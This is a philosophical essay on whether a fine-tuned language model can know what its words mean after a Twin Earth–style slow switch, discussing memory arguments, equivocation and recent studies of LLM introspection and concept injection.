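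Suppose a developer tells the recipe model that it has had further training but doesn't say on what text. A user asks which plant it meant when it wrote "Chicory is bitter". Its pretraining text probably included cookery writers explaining the British and American uses of "chicory", so it can describe both plants. But it doesn't know whether the later training text was British recipes, American recipes or legal contracts. If describing the two readings counts as recognizing them, and the model has no other evidence, Goldberg's principle implies that it doesn't know the content of its sentence. Brueckner could say that it still knows it was thinking that chicory is bitter.

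Without the developer's message, the model would be more like Henry. Kraay reports that Brueckner drew a similar distinction for a traveler who recalls an old thought about chicory. If she hasn't heard about the switches, her belief is true and justified but isn't knowledge, because a switch is a relevant alternative. If she has heard about them but doesn't know which world she is in, she loses her justification as well. One sentence in a prompt could likewise remove the model's justification without changing its weights.

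The message would cast more doubt on some words than on others. The model can name two plants that "chicory" might stand for, but it probably can't name a second candidate for "salt". Oddly, a model with wider reading would fail both Goldberg's principle and Goldman's test, while a model that had never come across the transatlantic difference would fail only Goldman's test. The less-read model wouldn't recognize a second reading of "chicory", so Goldberg's principle wouldn't apply to it, but it would be no better at telling the plants apart.

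Chatbots often describe themselves as trained in several stages, so something like the informed case may be normal for them, whereas a person would have to receive a very strange message to be in it. But the general statement that training has several stages gives a model little reason to doubt any particular word unless it also has reason to think the later text used that word differently.

*Externalism and “knowing what” one thinks* (2015) distinguishes knowing *that* one is thinking that water is wet from knowing *what* one is thinking, and argues that accounts like Burge's have secured only the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that whether someone counts as knowing what she thinks can depend on the purpose at hand. A cook who wants any bitter leaf for a salad can use the model's suggestion of chicory without knowing which plant it means, but a shopper in Boston with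 a recipe for braised chicory needs to know whether to look for pale heads or frilly leaves, and the model's saying "By 'chicory' I mean chicory" won't tell her.

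## Can the model still remember and reason with what it learned before the switch?

Burge's self-verifying judgments cover only what a person is thinking at the moment. But the traveler learned most of what he knows before he left Earth, so he has to rely on memory. The fine-tuned model likewise relies on pretraining for nearly everything it can say about history or the weather. If a word changes meaning after someone learns a fact with it, they may later recall a different fact, or combine the old one wrongly with something new.

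### The memory argument

Boghossian used memory to argue that the traveler never knew his own thoughts, even before anyone moved him. Suppose that on Earth, at time t₁, he thinks that water is wet and judges that he is thinking it. By time t₂ he has lived on Twin Earth for years, and his word has switched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in a form it adapts from Ludlow, which amounts to this:

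1. If the traveler forgets nothing, then whatever he knows at t₁ he still knows at t₂.
2. He forgets nothing.
3. At t₂, he doesn't know that at t₁ he was thinking that water is wet.
4. So he didn't know it at t₁ either.

Boghossian called the first premise "a platitude about memory and knowledge" (quoted in Jackman). The second is part of the story, since the move does nothing to the traveler's brain. The third assumes that the new concept has replaced the old one. Without the old concept, the traveler can't have any thought that involves it, including the thought that he once believed or considered something about water. Boghossian concluded that Burge's judgments are true when people make them but don't amount to knowledge.

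### Which premise is false?

Ludlow denies the first premise. He thinks what a memory is about depends on where the person is when he recalls it, so at t₂ the traveler's memories are about twin water. The traveler has forgotten nothing in the sense that nothing has gone wrong in his brain, but he has lost what he knew about his earlier thought. Tye held a similar view of memory, as did Bernecker at first.

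This seems to make memory unreliable. If the traveler says that as a child he thought water was delicious, he credits the child with a thought about XYZ, which the child never had. Ludlow replies that memory doesn't have to record old contents, only to give people information about the past in terms that suit their present surroundings. Someone who learned on Earth that he could drown in water will remember on Twin Earth that he can drown in twin water, which is what he needs to know there. Kraay accepts that this lets Ludlow reject the first premise, but objects that the traveler then can't remember his earlier thoughts about water at all.

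Tye supported the shifting view with the traveler's remark that he drinks only water now but many years ago drank "water fortified by gin". He took both uses of "water" to stand for XYZ, because the remark compares the traveler's past habits with his present ones. But Heal's two readings of the remark showed that both uses could equally stand for H₂O. The comparison is a reason to treat the two uses alike, but it gives no reason to think that it was the memory that changed.

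Brueckner denies the second premise. He says the traveler has forgotten something if he tries to recall what he was thinking and comes up with a thought about a different liquid. Kraay replies that forgetting is only one kind of memory failure. If a botched lobotomy had destroyed a patient's memories of her past, we wouldn't say she had merely forgotten it. Kraay's distinction is easier to see with an adapter. If attaching one changes what the model's old sentences are about, it seems odd to call this forgetting, since the model still has everything it had stored.

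Brueckner and Burge also point out that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Someone who drives into Henry's district of fake barns may stop knowing there is a barn nearby, though his memory is perfect. The traveler could lose knowledge in the same way when he is switched. This is perhaps the best reply to the argument, because it shows that the "platitude" is false without requiring any particular theory of memory.

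Burge denies the third premise. He thinks memory normally preserves the content of the earlier thought through a causal connection to it. So at t₂ the traveler can still know he was thinking that water is wet, even though he couldn't tell that thought from one about twin water. Burge doesn't accept Ludlow's view that present surroundings determine the content of every thought, which would rule this out.

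Ludlow also has a better objection, in which the traveler falls into some XYZ and reasons, "I am thinking that water is wet, and I thought so once on Earth, so I have thought it at least twice." If memory preserves the old content, he has had two different thoughts once each, and his reasoning fails. Kraay accepts this result and compares the traveler to someone who sees Venus in the morning and in the evening, under two names, and concludes that she has seen two stars. People do sometimes reason badly without being able to tell, but Boghossian thinks externalism makes this much too easy.

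In *Slow switching and the psychology of memory* (*Mind & Language*), Richardson argues that both sides have overlooked scientific findings about memory. He defends externalism against the memory argument with a theory of what episodic memories (memories of particular events) represent. He expects an approach like this to replace treatments that rely on reflection alone.

This is a sensible direction, though the evidence might not decide between Burge and Ludlow. Psychologists have long found that people partly reconstruct events when they recall them. Ludlow could say that the traveler reconstructs his childhood swim using his present concepts, while Burge could say that the reconstruction is still about H₂O because the swim caused it.

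### Pavarotti on two planets

Boghossian's best-known example of undetectable bad reasoning is about the tenor Luciano Pavarotti. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* tells it, an opera fan named Peter once saw Pavarotti swimming in Lake Taupo. Someone then moves Peter to Twin Earth without his noticing, and he goes on listening to opera there. Years later he reasons:

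- Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
- The singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti.
- So the singer I heard yesterday once swam in Lake Taupo.

The first premise comes from a memory of Pavarotti, and the second from hearing Twin Pavarotti. Each seems to be true of the man it came from. But the conclusion is false, because the singer Peter heard yesterday has never been near Earth's Lake Taupo. Peter has equivocated, meaning he used one word in two senses as if it had only one. People can ordinarily catch this mistake by thinking harder about what they mean, but Peter can't, because the two senses seem exactly the same to him.

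Boghossian points out in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* that we distinguish between people who lack information and people who misuse the information they have, and call only the second group irrational. He gives the example of a television pundit who said he had been on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him. The pundit could have noticed the conflict just by thinking about it, whereas Peter would have to learn about his journey. Yet if externalists are right about what Peter's words mean, he has made a simple logical error. So externalists must deny that he made one, call him irrational, or accept that a rational person can't always avoid simple logical errors by reflection.

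Burge and the philosopher Stephen Schiffer deny that Peter equivocates. *Unsafe reasoning* (Faria, 2009) compares their view to the way pronouns work. In "Laura was confident that she would get the prize", the word "she" takes its reference from "Laura". Similarly, when Peter uses "Pavarotti" again in the same piece of reasoning, the name keeps the reference it had the first time. His reasoning is then valid, but his second premise is false. He has made an ordinary mistake in thinking that the man he heard yesterday is the one he saw swimming.

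*The transparency of mental content revisited* (Boghossian, 2010) repeats the philosopher Jessica Brown's objection that this makes content depend on the order of the premises. If Peter had started from yesterday's performance, both uses of the name would have referred to Twin Pavarotti, and the premise about the lake would have been false instead. It is hard to believe that he changes who a memory is about just by recalling it second. *Dangerous Liaisons* (de Sá Pereira, 2019) adds that even if Burge is right and the reasoning is valid, Peter doesn't know which piece of reasoning he is carrying out.

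Gerken allows that Peter uses two concepts, and explains why he is still rational. On his account, Peter presupposes that the two concepts are the same, which is false but warranted. This presupposition consists in Peter's skill at handling concepts as he reasons, not in an extra premise he holds in mind. The skill normally leads to true conclusions, and Gerken thinks it even gives Peter some warrant for his false one.

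Faria describes a more ordinary case. A man pets a friendly golden retriever in his neighbor's yard. A few days later he sees a restless one there, assumes it is the same dog, and concludes that the neighborhood has a dog that is both friendly and restless. But the neighbor breeds retrievers, and he had seen two dogs from one litter. Faria thinks that reasoning always depends on assumptions like this, which only experience can confirm, so people need some luck to reason well, and Peter reasons badly because he has worse luck.

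Gerken's account seems the most plausible of these. Unlike Burge's, it doesn't depend on the order of the premises, and it explains the difference between Peter and the pundit. Treating a repeated name as the name of one man is a good habit that happened to fail in Peter's case, but the pundit showed no comparable skill when he overlooked the help he had received. Gerken's account also applies easily to a language model, which can treat two uses of a word alike without having any belief about them.

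### What did Cook's crew drink?

Suppose the model learned from Earth text that the crew of the explorer James Cook drank water. Then it learned from Twin Earth chemistry books that water is XYZ. When a user asks what Cook's crew drank, it writes:

- Cook's crew drank water.
- Water is XYZ.
- So Cook's crew drank XYZ.

Twin Earth's history is much like Earth's, so there was a Twin Cook whose crew drank XYZ. We therefore have to ask what "Cook" refers to, as well as "water".

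| Reading | "Cook's crew drank water" | "Water is XYZ" | "Cook's crew drank XYZ" | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, both words switched | True, about Twin Cook | True | True, about Twin Cook | Yes |
| Replacement, only "water" switched | False | True | False | Yes |
| Addition, each premise keeping the meaning it had in its source | True | True | False | No |
| Preservation, with the premise about Cook first | True | False | False | Yes |
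| Preservation, with the premise about chemistry first | False | True | False | Yes |

If both words have switched, all three sentences the model writes are true, but partly by luck, because it learned the first from text about a different man and a different liquid. If Twin Cook's crew had drunk only beer, the model could have written the same three sentences, and two of them would have been false.

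The second row is more likely if the later text consists of chemistry books, which mention water often and Cook rarely, because "water" could then switch long before "Cook" did. Ludlow's defense of shifting memory works poorly in this case. "You can drown in water" remains true when "water" changes from meaning H₂O to meaning XYZ, but "Cook's crew drank water" doesn't, because it reports what particular people drank. A partial switch is therefore more likely to make historical statements false than general statements about what water does.

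On the addition reading, the model makes Peter's mistake of inferring a falsehood from two truths. Preservation makes the reasoning valid, but which premise is false then depends on their order. When a model writes its premises down, they have an order, since the first is part of the text it uses to produce the second. But it might answer "XYZ" without writing any premises, and then there would be no first use of "water" for a later one to take its meaning from.

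The philosopher François Recanati suggests that neither of Peter's uses of "Pavarotti" has a definite reference, because Peter has confused two men. If the model's "water" is indefinite in the same way, each premise is true on one reading of the word and false on the other. The reasoning is valid on either reading, as long as we use the same one throughout. The conclusion is false as long as "Cook" still refers to Cook.

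Valid reasoning is supposed to lead from truths only to other truths, and on the addition reading the model's reasoning about Cook doesn't. That is a problem for saying that the model reasons well and is just unlucky in its training, even though its reasoning meets a narrower, syntactic standard of validity in every row of the table. This standard, which Boghossian mentions in *Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"* (2014), requires only that the right expressions recur in the right places, whatever they refer to. Peter's reasoning counts as valid by it, and it is a natural standard for a model, which works with strings of tokens.

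Rereading the argument wouldn't help the model find the mistake, because it would see the word "water" in both the premises and the conclusion and approve the step. Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, argues that on Burge's view of content, a slow switch can prevent people from knowing their own reasons for a belief. This matters because Burge bases people's entitlement to self-knowledge on their ability to review their reasons.

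The answer about Cook is harmless, but "chicory" could cause more trouble. A model might learn from American text that chicory has frilly leaves, and from British recipes that it holds together when halved and braised. Both are true, but the writers meant different plants. If the model combines them and tells a cook to halve and braise a head of frilly leaves, the leaves will probably fall apart in the pan.

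### Facts without episodes

The memory argument is about the traveler's knowledge of a thought he once had. Developers don't usually train a model on its own conversations, so if it wrote "I am thinking that water is wet" before fine-tuning, its weights contain no trace of that. The second premise is then false because the model doesn't retain its earlier thoughts, if it had any, so the argument can't show that the model didn't know them at the time.

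The model does retain facts, but its weights don't record which text changed them. It can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word without any record of having read it. When the traveler remembers a swim, he may also remember the lake, the summer and who was with him, and these details tie the memory to Earth.

Preservation is harder to defend for a model because Burge relies on a causal connection between a memory and the particular thought it recalls. The sentence "Cook's crew drank water" has many causes in the pretraining text, and later text about water has adjusted the same weights, so there is no single earlier thought whose content the model could preserve. Richardson's theory is about memories of events, so it isn't clear that it applies to a model at all.

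A developer could give the model something closer to a memory by saving its old conversations and putting one in the prompt. The model wrote "water" in that conversation before fine-tuning, so the word there refers to H₂O, if the model's words refer at all. When the fine-tuned model answers a question about the conversation, its own use of "water" might inherit the old reference, just as a belief inherits content from the thought that caused it on Gibbons's account. The traveler's use of "water" could inherit the old reference in the same way when he reads an old diary.

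### Asking the old checkpoint

A developer can run the old checkpoint beside the new model and ask both the same questions, which the traveler can't do with his earlier self. If she asks what Cook's crew drank, the old checkpoint might output "H₂O" and the new model "XYZ". She would then know that the answer had changed, but not whether the two answers disagree about one liquid or describe two different liquids.

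When the text from the two planets matches, fine-tuning makes the same changes to the weights whichever planet the text came from, so comparing the checkpoints from before and after can't show which planet it was. A developer who knows that "water" has switched knows it from her records of where the text came from, together with some theory of reference. She doesn't need to run the old checkpoint.

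The new model can't consult the old checkpoint, so it learns nothing from the comparison unless someone gives it the results. If the developer puts the old answers in the prompt, the model can learn how its answers have changed. If she also says where the training text came from, it may be able to work out that the old checkpoint's "water" stands for a different liquid. This could count as knowledge, if a model can know anything, but the model would get it by reading the prompt, as a user could. It wouldn't be the kind of self-knowledge Burge defended, which people have without investigating.

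It seems better to treat the old and new checkpoints as two systems with a shared past than as the same model. The new checkpoint then has no more access to the old one's knowledge than one person has to another's. Treating them as the same model would let us say that the model has known what it meant all along, but it would also imply that the model both knows and doesn't know the same thing at the same moment, in two copies.

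Still, reading about the old checkpoint could help the new model reason. Boghossian observes that anyone who has two concepts can normally ask whether they apply to the same thing. Peter can ask whether coriander is diamond, for example. But he can't deliberately ask whether water is twin water, because he would use the word "water" for both and think he was asking whether water is water. Once the new model has read about the old checkpoint, it can use the phrase "what the old checkpoint called 'water'" for H₂O. It could then write that Cook's crew drank what the old checkpoint called "water", and it would no longer be inclined to conclude that they drank XYZ.

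To do this, the model would have to distinguish the facts it learned before fine-tuning from those it learned later, and its weights don't record that. The developer could find out by testing the old checkpoint. If the old checkpoint already produces the sentence "Cook's crew drank water", the model learned it from Earth text. But if the later text also describes Twin Cook's voyages, the new model's sentence has sources on both planets, and testing the old checkpoint won't show which crew it is about.

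## Could a model find out that its words have switched?

A developer who puts an old checkpoint's answers in the prompt gives the model outside information. Some researchers think that models can also get information by introspecting on their own states. If so, a model might be able to discover by itself that one of its words had switched.

### What counts as introspection

Chatbots readily describe how they work, but their training text is full of people describing how people work. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it wrote it. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing.

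Comșa and Shanahan call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped to cause the report. A model's account of how it wrote a poem fails this test, because it most likely just imitates what human writers say. They think Gemini's report about its sampling temperature passes. This setting controls how randomly the software picks each word from the likely ones. Running at a low temperature, Gemini noted that its answers had been consistent and focused, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. The temperature helped to cause this report by affecting the answers Gemini based it on.

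Song, Lederman and colleagues object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that this makes introspection too easy. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report a fever without introspecting. They require privileged access, meaning the model must learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the human example of hunger, which people notice without observing their own behavior.

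Song and colleagues also tested whether four models could judge their own sampling temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

### Near copies

Song also looked for privileged access to knowledge of language. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured what 21 open models knew about grammar in two ways, using 1,048 pairs of similar sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical. The direct measure compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences:

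ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The other measure, ΔMeta, compared the probabilities of the model's possible answers to questions such as which sentence was better English.

A model's answers might match its own probabilities only because similar models tend to agree about grammar. To test this, the researchers compared each model with others, including near copies that differed only in their random starting weights. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a near copy's. The researchers found no such advantage. On the 294 pairs on which the models differed enough to be informative, the correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. An experiment on predicting words gave the same result.

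The matching-text model and its counterpart are perfect copies, with identical weights. If we call them A and B, then ΔDirect is the same for both, and so

corr(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_A) = corr(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_B).

A's answers describe B as well as they describe A, so a test of this kind could never show that A had self-knowledge that wasn't also true of B.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behavior did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior. But it calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

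### Noticing an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed models' internal states and checked whether the models noticed. To get a vector for the concept of dust, for example, he recorded a model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the vector to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

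With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable, and later models may well do better.

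It is less clear what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can notice something unusual without being able to tell what it is.

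Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. If models mainly detect that something is unusual, that ability won't help them detect a slow switch, because nothing about the model's activity for "water" is unusual after fine-tuning on matching text.

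A model's activity can also contain information that its reports leave out. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in pretraining, a simple classifier could find the altered sentence from the model's activity 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of the base model's training, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a model's behavior but had almost no effect on its reports, although the model could learn to name the state perfectly.

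### Reporting what fine-tuning taught

The experiment closest to the fine-tuned model's situation is in Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They used adapters to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Each character gave a fixed importance to each of five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about noise and little about price when choosing between washing machines. The training data contained only the resulting choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute.

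At an early checkpoint, the model's choices already correlated well with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated poorly with its choices (0.25). At a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

The reports might have been accurate without depending on the process they described. To check this, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters, one pair for each new character, with one adapter in each pair built on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns for choosing and reporting had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't settle the question for a single model, but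 the results suggest that accurate reports tend to draw on the same learned information as the choices.

This is good evidence that a model can sometimes report what it learned from fine-tuning without having seen a description of it. In the differing-text case, a model might likewise be able to report that it had come to connect water with XYZ.

But suppose one attribute of a washing machine is how much water it uses, and a developer on Twin Earth trains the same model on the same choices. If a model's words take their reference from its training text, the model on Earth learns to favor machines that use less H₂O, and the one on Twin Earth learns to favor machines that use less XYZ. The two models have the same weights, give the same reports and get the same similarity score. Both accurately report that they favor machines that use less "water", but their reports don't show which liquid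 that is.

### What the weights leave out

All these experiments compare a model's report with something inside the model or with a setting that controls its output, but the difference between water and twin water is outside the model. Lindsey requires that a model's description of an internal state would change if the state did. In the matching-text case, what a word refers to can differ while the internal states stay the same, so a report that depends only on those states can't track the difference.

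Suppose Lindsey injected the vector for "water" into both models, and both reported a thought about water. The reports would be identical, so he would have to count both as correct. If the models have thoughts, Burge would also count both as correct, because each model's word "water" would refer to the same liquid as its thought. A model could therefore pass the test every time without knowing which liquid its thought is about.

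Better tools for reading the weights wouldn't help. Let *w* be a complete record of everything inside the model. Someone who wants to know which planet the fine-tuning text came from can use Bayes' rule:

P(Twin Earth | *w*) / P(Earth | *w*) = [P(*w* | Twin Earth) / P(*w* | Earth)] × [P(Twin Earth) / P(Earth)].

In the matching-text case, *w* is equally likely either way, so the first ratio on the right is 1. After reading every weight, the researcher should give Twin Earth the same odds as before.

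*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) draws a similar conclusion. Chalmers proposes "thought logging" systems, which would use facts about a model's computation to list its beliefs and goals over time. If externalism is true, these systems would also need facts about the model's environment. When those facts are missing, he suggests recording narrow content, or replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". This might be enough to explain much of what a model does. But a log of narrow content couldn't show whether the meaning of "water" had switched, and it is hard to say where "here" is for a model trained on text from two planets.

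*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) goes further and argues that much research on explaining AI systems has wrongly looked for content in their internal organization. This criticism is right if the aim is to know whether "Water is H₂O" is true when a model writes it, but it seems too harsh if the aim is to predict what a model will write, since the two models trained on matching text will write the same things.

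*Content and Self-Knowledge* quotes Donald Davidson's discussion of a comparison with sunburn. You can tell what condition your skin is in by examining it, but not whether the sun caused that condition. Davidson thought the comparison was misleading as an account of how people know their own thoughts, and he may be right about "I am thinking that water is wet". But whether a word has switched is a question about causes, and the comparison seems to fit that question well.

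### Reasoning without looking

Some philosophers worry that externalism would make it too easy to learn about one's environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If I am thinking that water is wet, then a certain condition holds in my environment.
2. I am thinking that water is wet.
3. So the condition holds.

If externalists can know the first premise from thought experiments alone, and people know their own thoughts without investigation, then anyone could establish a fact about the outside world by reasoning alone, which seems absurd. Some externalists reply that knowing the first premise requires investigation. Others accept both premises but deny that deducing the conclusion from them gives anyone a new reason to believe it.

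Even if the argument works, a model can't use it to detect a switch. Suppose the condition is that the thinker's environment contains water, or people who have the concept of water. The model could write "So there is water, or people with the concept of water, in my environment" before or after a complete switch, and the sentence would be true each time, though after the switch it would be about a different liquid.

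### When the old and new texts clash

Ordinary coins have their value stamped on them, unlike the identical coins in Boghossian's example. He points out that even then people infer what a coin is worth from the stamp and what they know about money, rather than simply seeing it.

Training on texts that differ leaves traces of the difference in the weights. A model that reviewed what it could write about water might find two equally detailed chemistries, one in which water is H₂O and another in which it is XYZ. This would show that its training text contained two accounts that at least seemed incompatible.

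The clash wouldn't show that there were two liquids, because chemists might have changed their minds or a developer might have planted a false claim. The hoaxers' books would also produce the same clash. The model could reason that hoaxers rarely write a whole library of consistent chemistry, but a historian reasons the same way about a suspicious document. Models also don't always reconsider when they have reason to. When Slocum and colleagues told models to doubt their fine-tuning, the models mostly stuck to what it had taught them.

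Finding the clash might count as introspection on Comșa and Shanahan's definition, if the model's report of the clash depends on its stored information. But a user could find the same clash by asking the model a few questions about chemistry. Unless the model can find it more reliably or with less computation than the user can, it doesn't have the privileged access that Song, Lederman and colleagues require. Inferring from the clash that there is a second liquid takes ordinary empirical reasoning, whether the model or the user does it.

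### Records and developers

When the text from the two environments matches, it contains no conflict that would reveal a switch, so someone has to look up where the text came from. Good training records could establish its source, but a follower of Evans and a follower of Kripke could still disagree about whether "water" had switched.

Training records are often incomplete. Song, Mahowald and Hu list no training cutoff date for the Qwen2.5 and Mistral models they tested. Rubin and colleagues chose OLMo 3 because its developers have published its weights from every stage of training. That is unusually open, but weights alone wouldn't show which planet matching text came from.

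A model with a search tool could read its own training records, as any user could. Its developer could also train it on documents about its training, so that it answers "My latest text came from Twin Earth" without looking anything up. This would seem more like self-knowledge, though Lindsey points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting anything. If the developer gave the Earth-trained counterpart the same documents, it would wrongly give the same answer.

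The simplest method is for the developer to tell the model what she did. If she writes "Your word 'water' no longer refers to water", the model might read the second "water" in its own sense and find the sentence absurd. It would be clearer to write "Your latest text came from people whose lakes contain a different chemical from the one in your earlier text".

People learn a good deal about themselves from others. For example, a woman knows where she was born because her parents told her or because she has seen her birth certificate. A model could likewise learn about the switch from a trustworthy developer's message, although anyone else who read the message could learn about it too.

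The philosopher Alex Byrne distinguishes two kinds of access to your own thoughts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his distinction. You have privileged access if you are better placed than other people to know your thoughts, and peculiar access if you have a way of knowing them that other people lack. A model has neither when the question is whether its word "water" has switched meaning, because it has to use the same evidence as everyone else and its developer is better placed to find out.

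### Testing the liquid

Chemistry can distinguish the two liquids. An electric current splits H₂O into hydrogen and oxygen, with about twice as much hydrogen by volume, and XYZ would presumably produce something else. But this test identifies only the liquid in the flask, so a model running a laboratory in Leeds would find H₂O in the tap water whether or not its word "water" had switched.

If deployment fixes reference, the right sample to test comes from the users' taps. If the training text fixes it, the sample has to come from where the writers lived, and the model needs records to identify that place. It also needs chemistry. In 1750, perfect records could have shown that a text came from Twin Earth, but nobody could have known that the liquid there was different.

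The traveler can run the test more easily, because he has XYZ in his kitchen. If he learned at school that water was H₂O, the result will surprise him. He might conclude that his teachers were wrong, that he had made a mistake in the test, or that he was no longer on Earth. He would need more outside evidence to decide between these, such as a record of his journey or a confession from whoever moved him. This would also be ordinary empirical inquiry, which Burge's defense of self-knowledge was never meant to make unnecessary.

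His body would provide another clue at first, because people are mostly water (a complication the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks readers to ignore). In the first days after the move, a blood test would find H₂O in him and XYZ in everyone else. After several years of drinking XYZ, he would have almost no H₂O left, and his word would probably have switched. He would then have to rely on other people's records, as the matching-text model does from its first step of fine-tuning.
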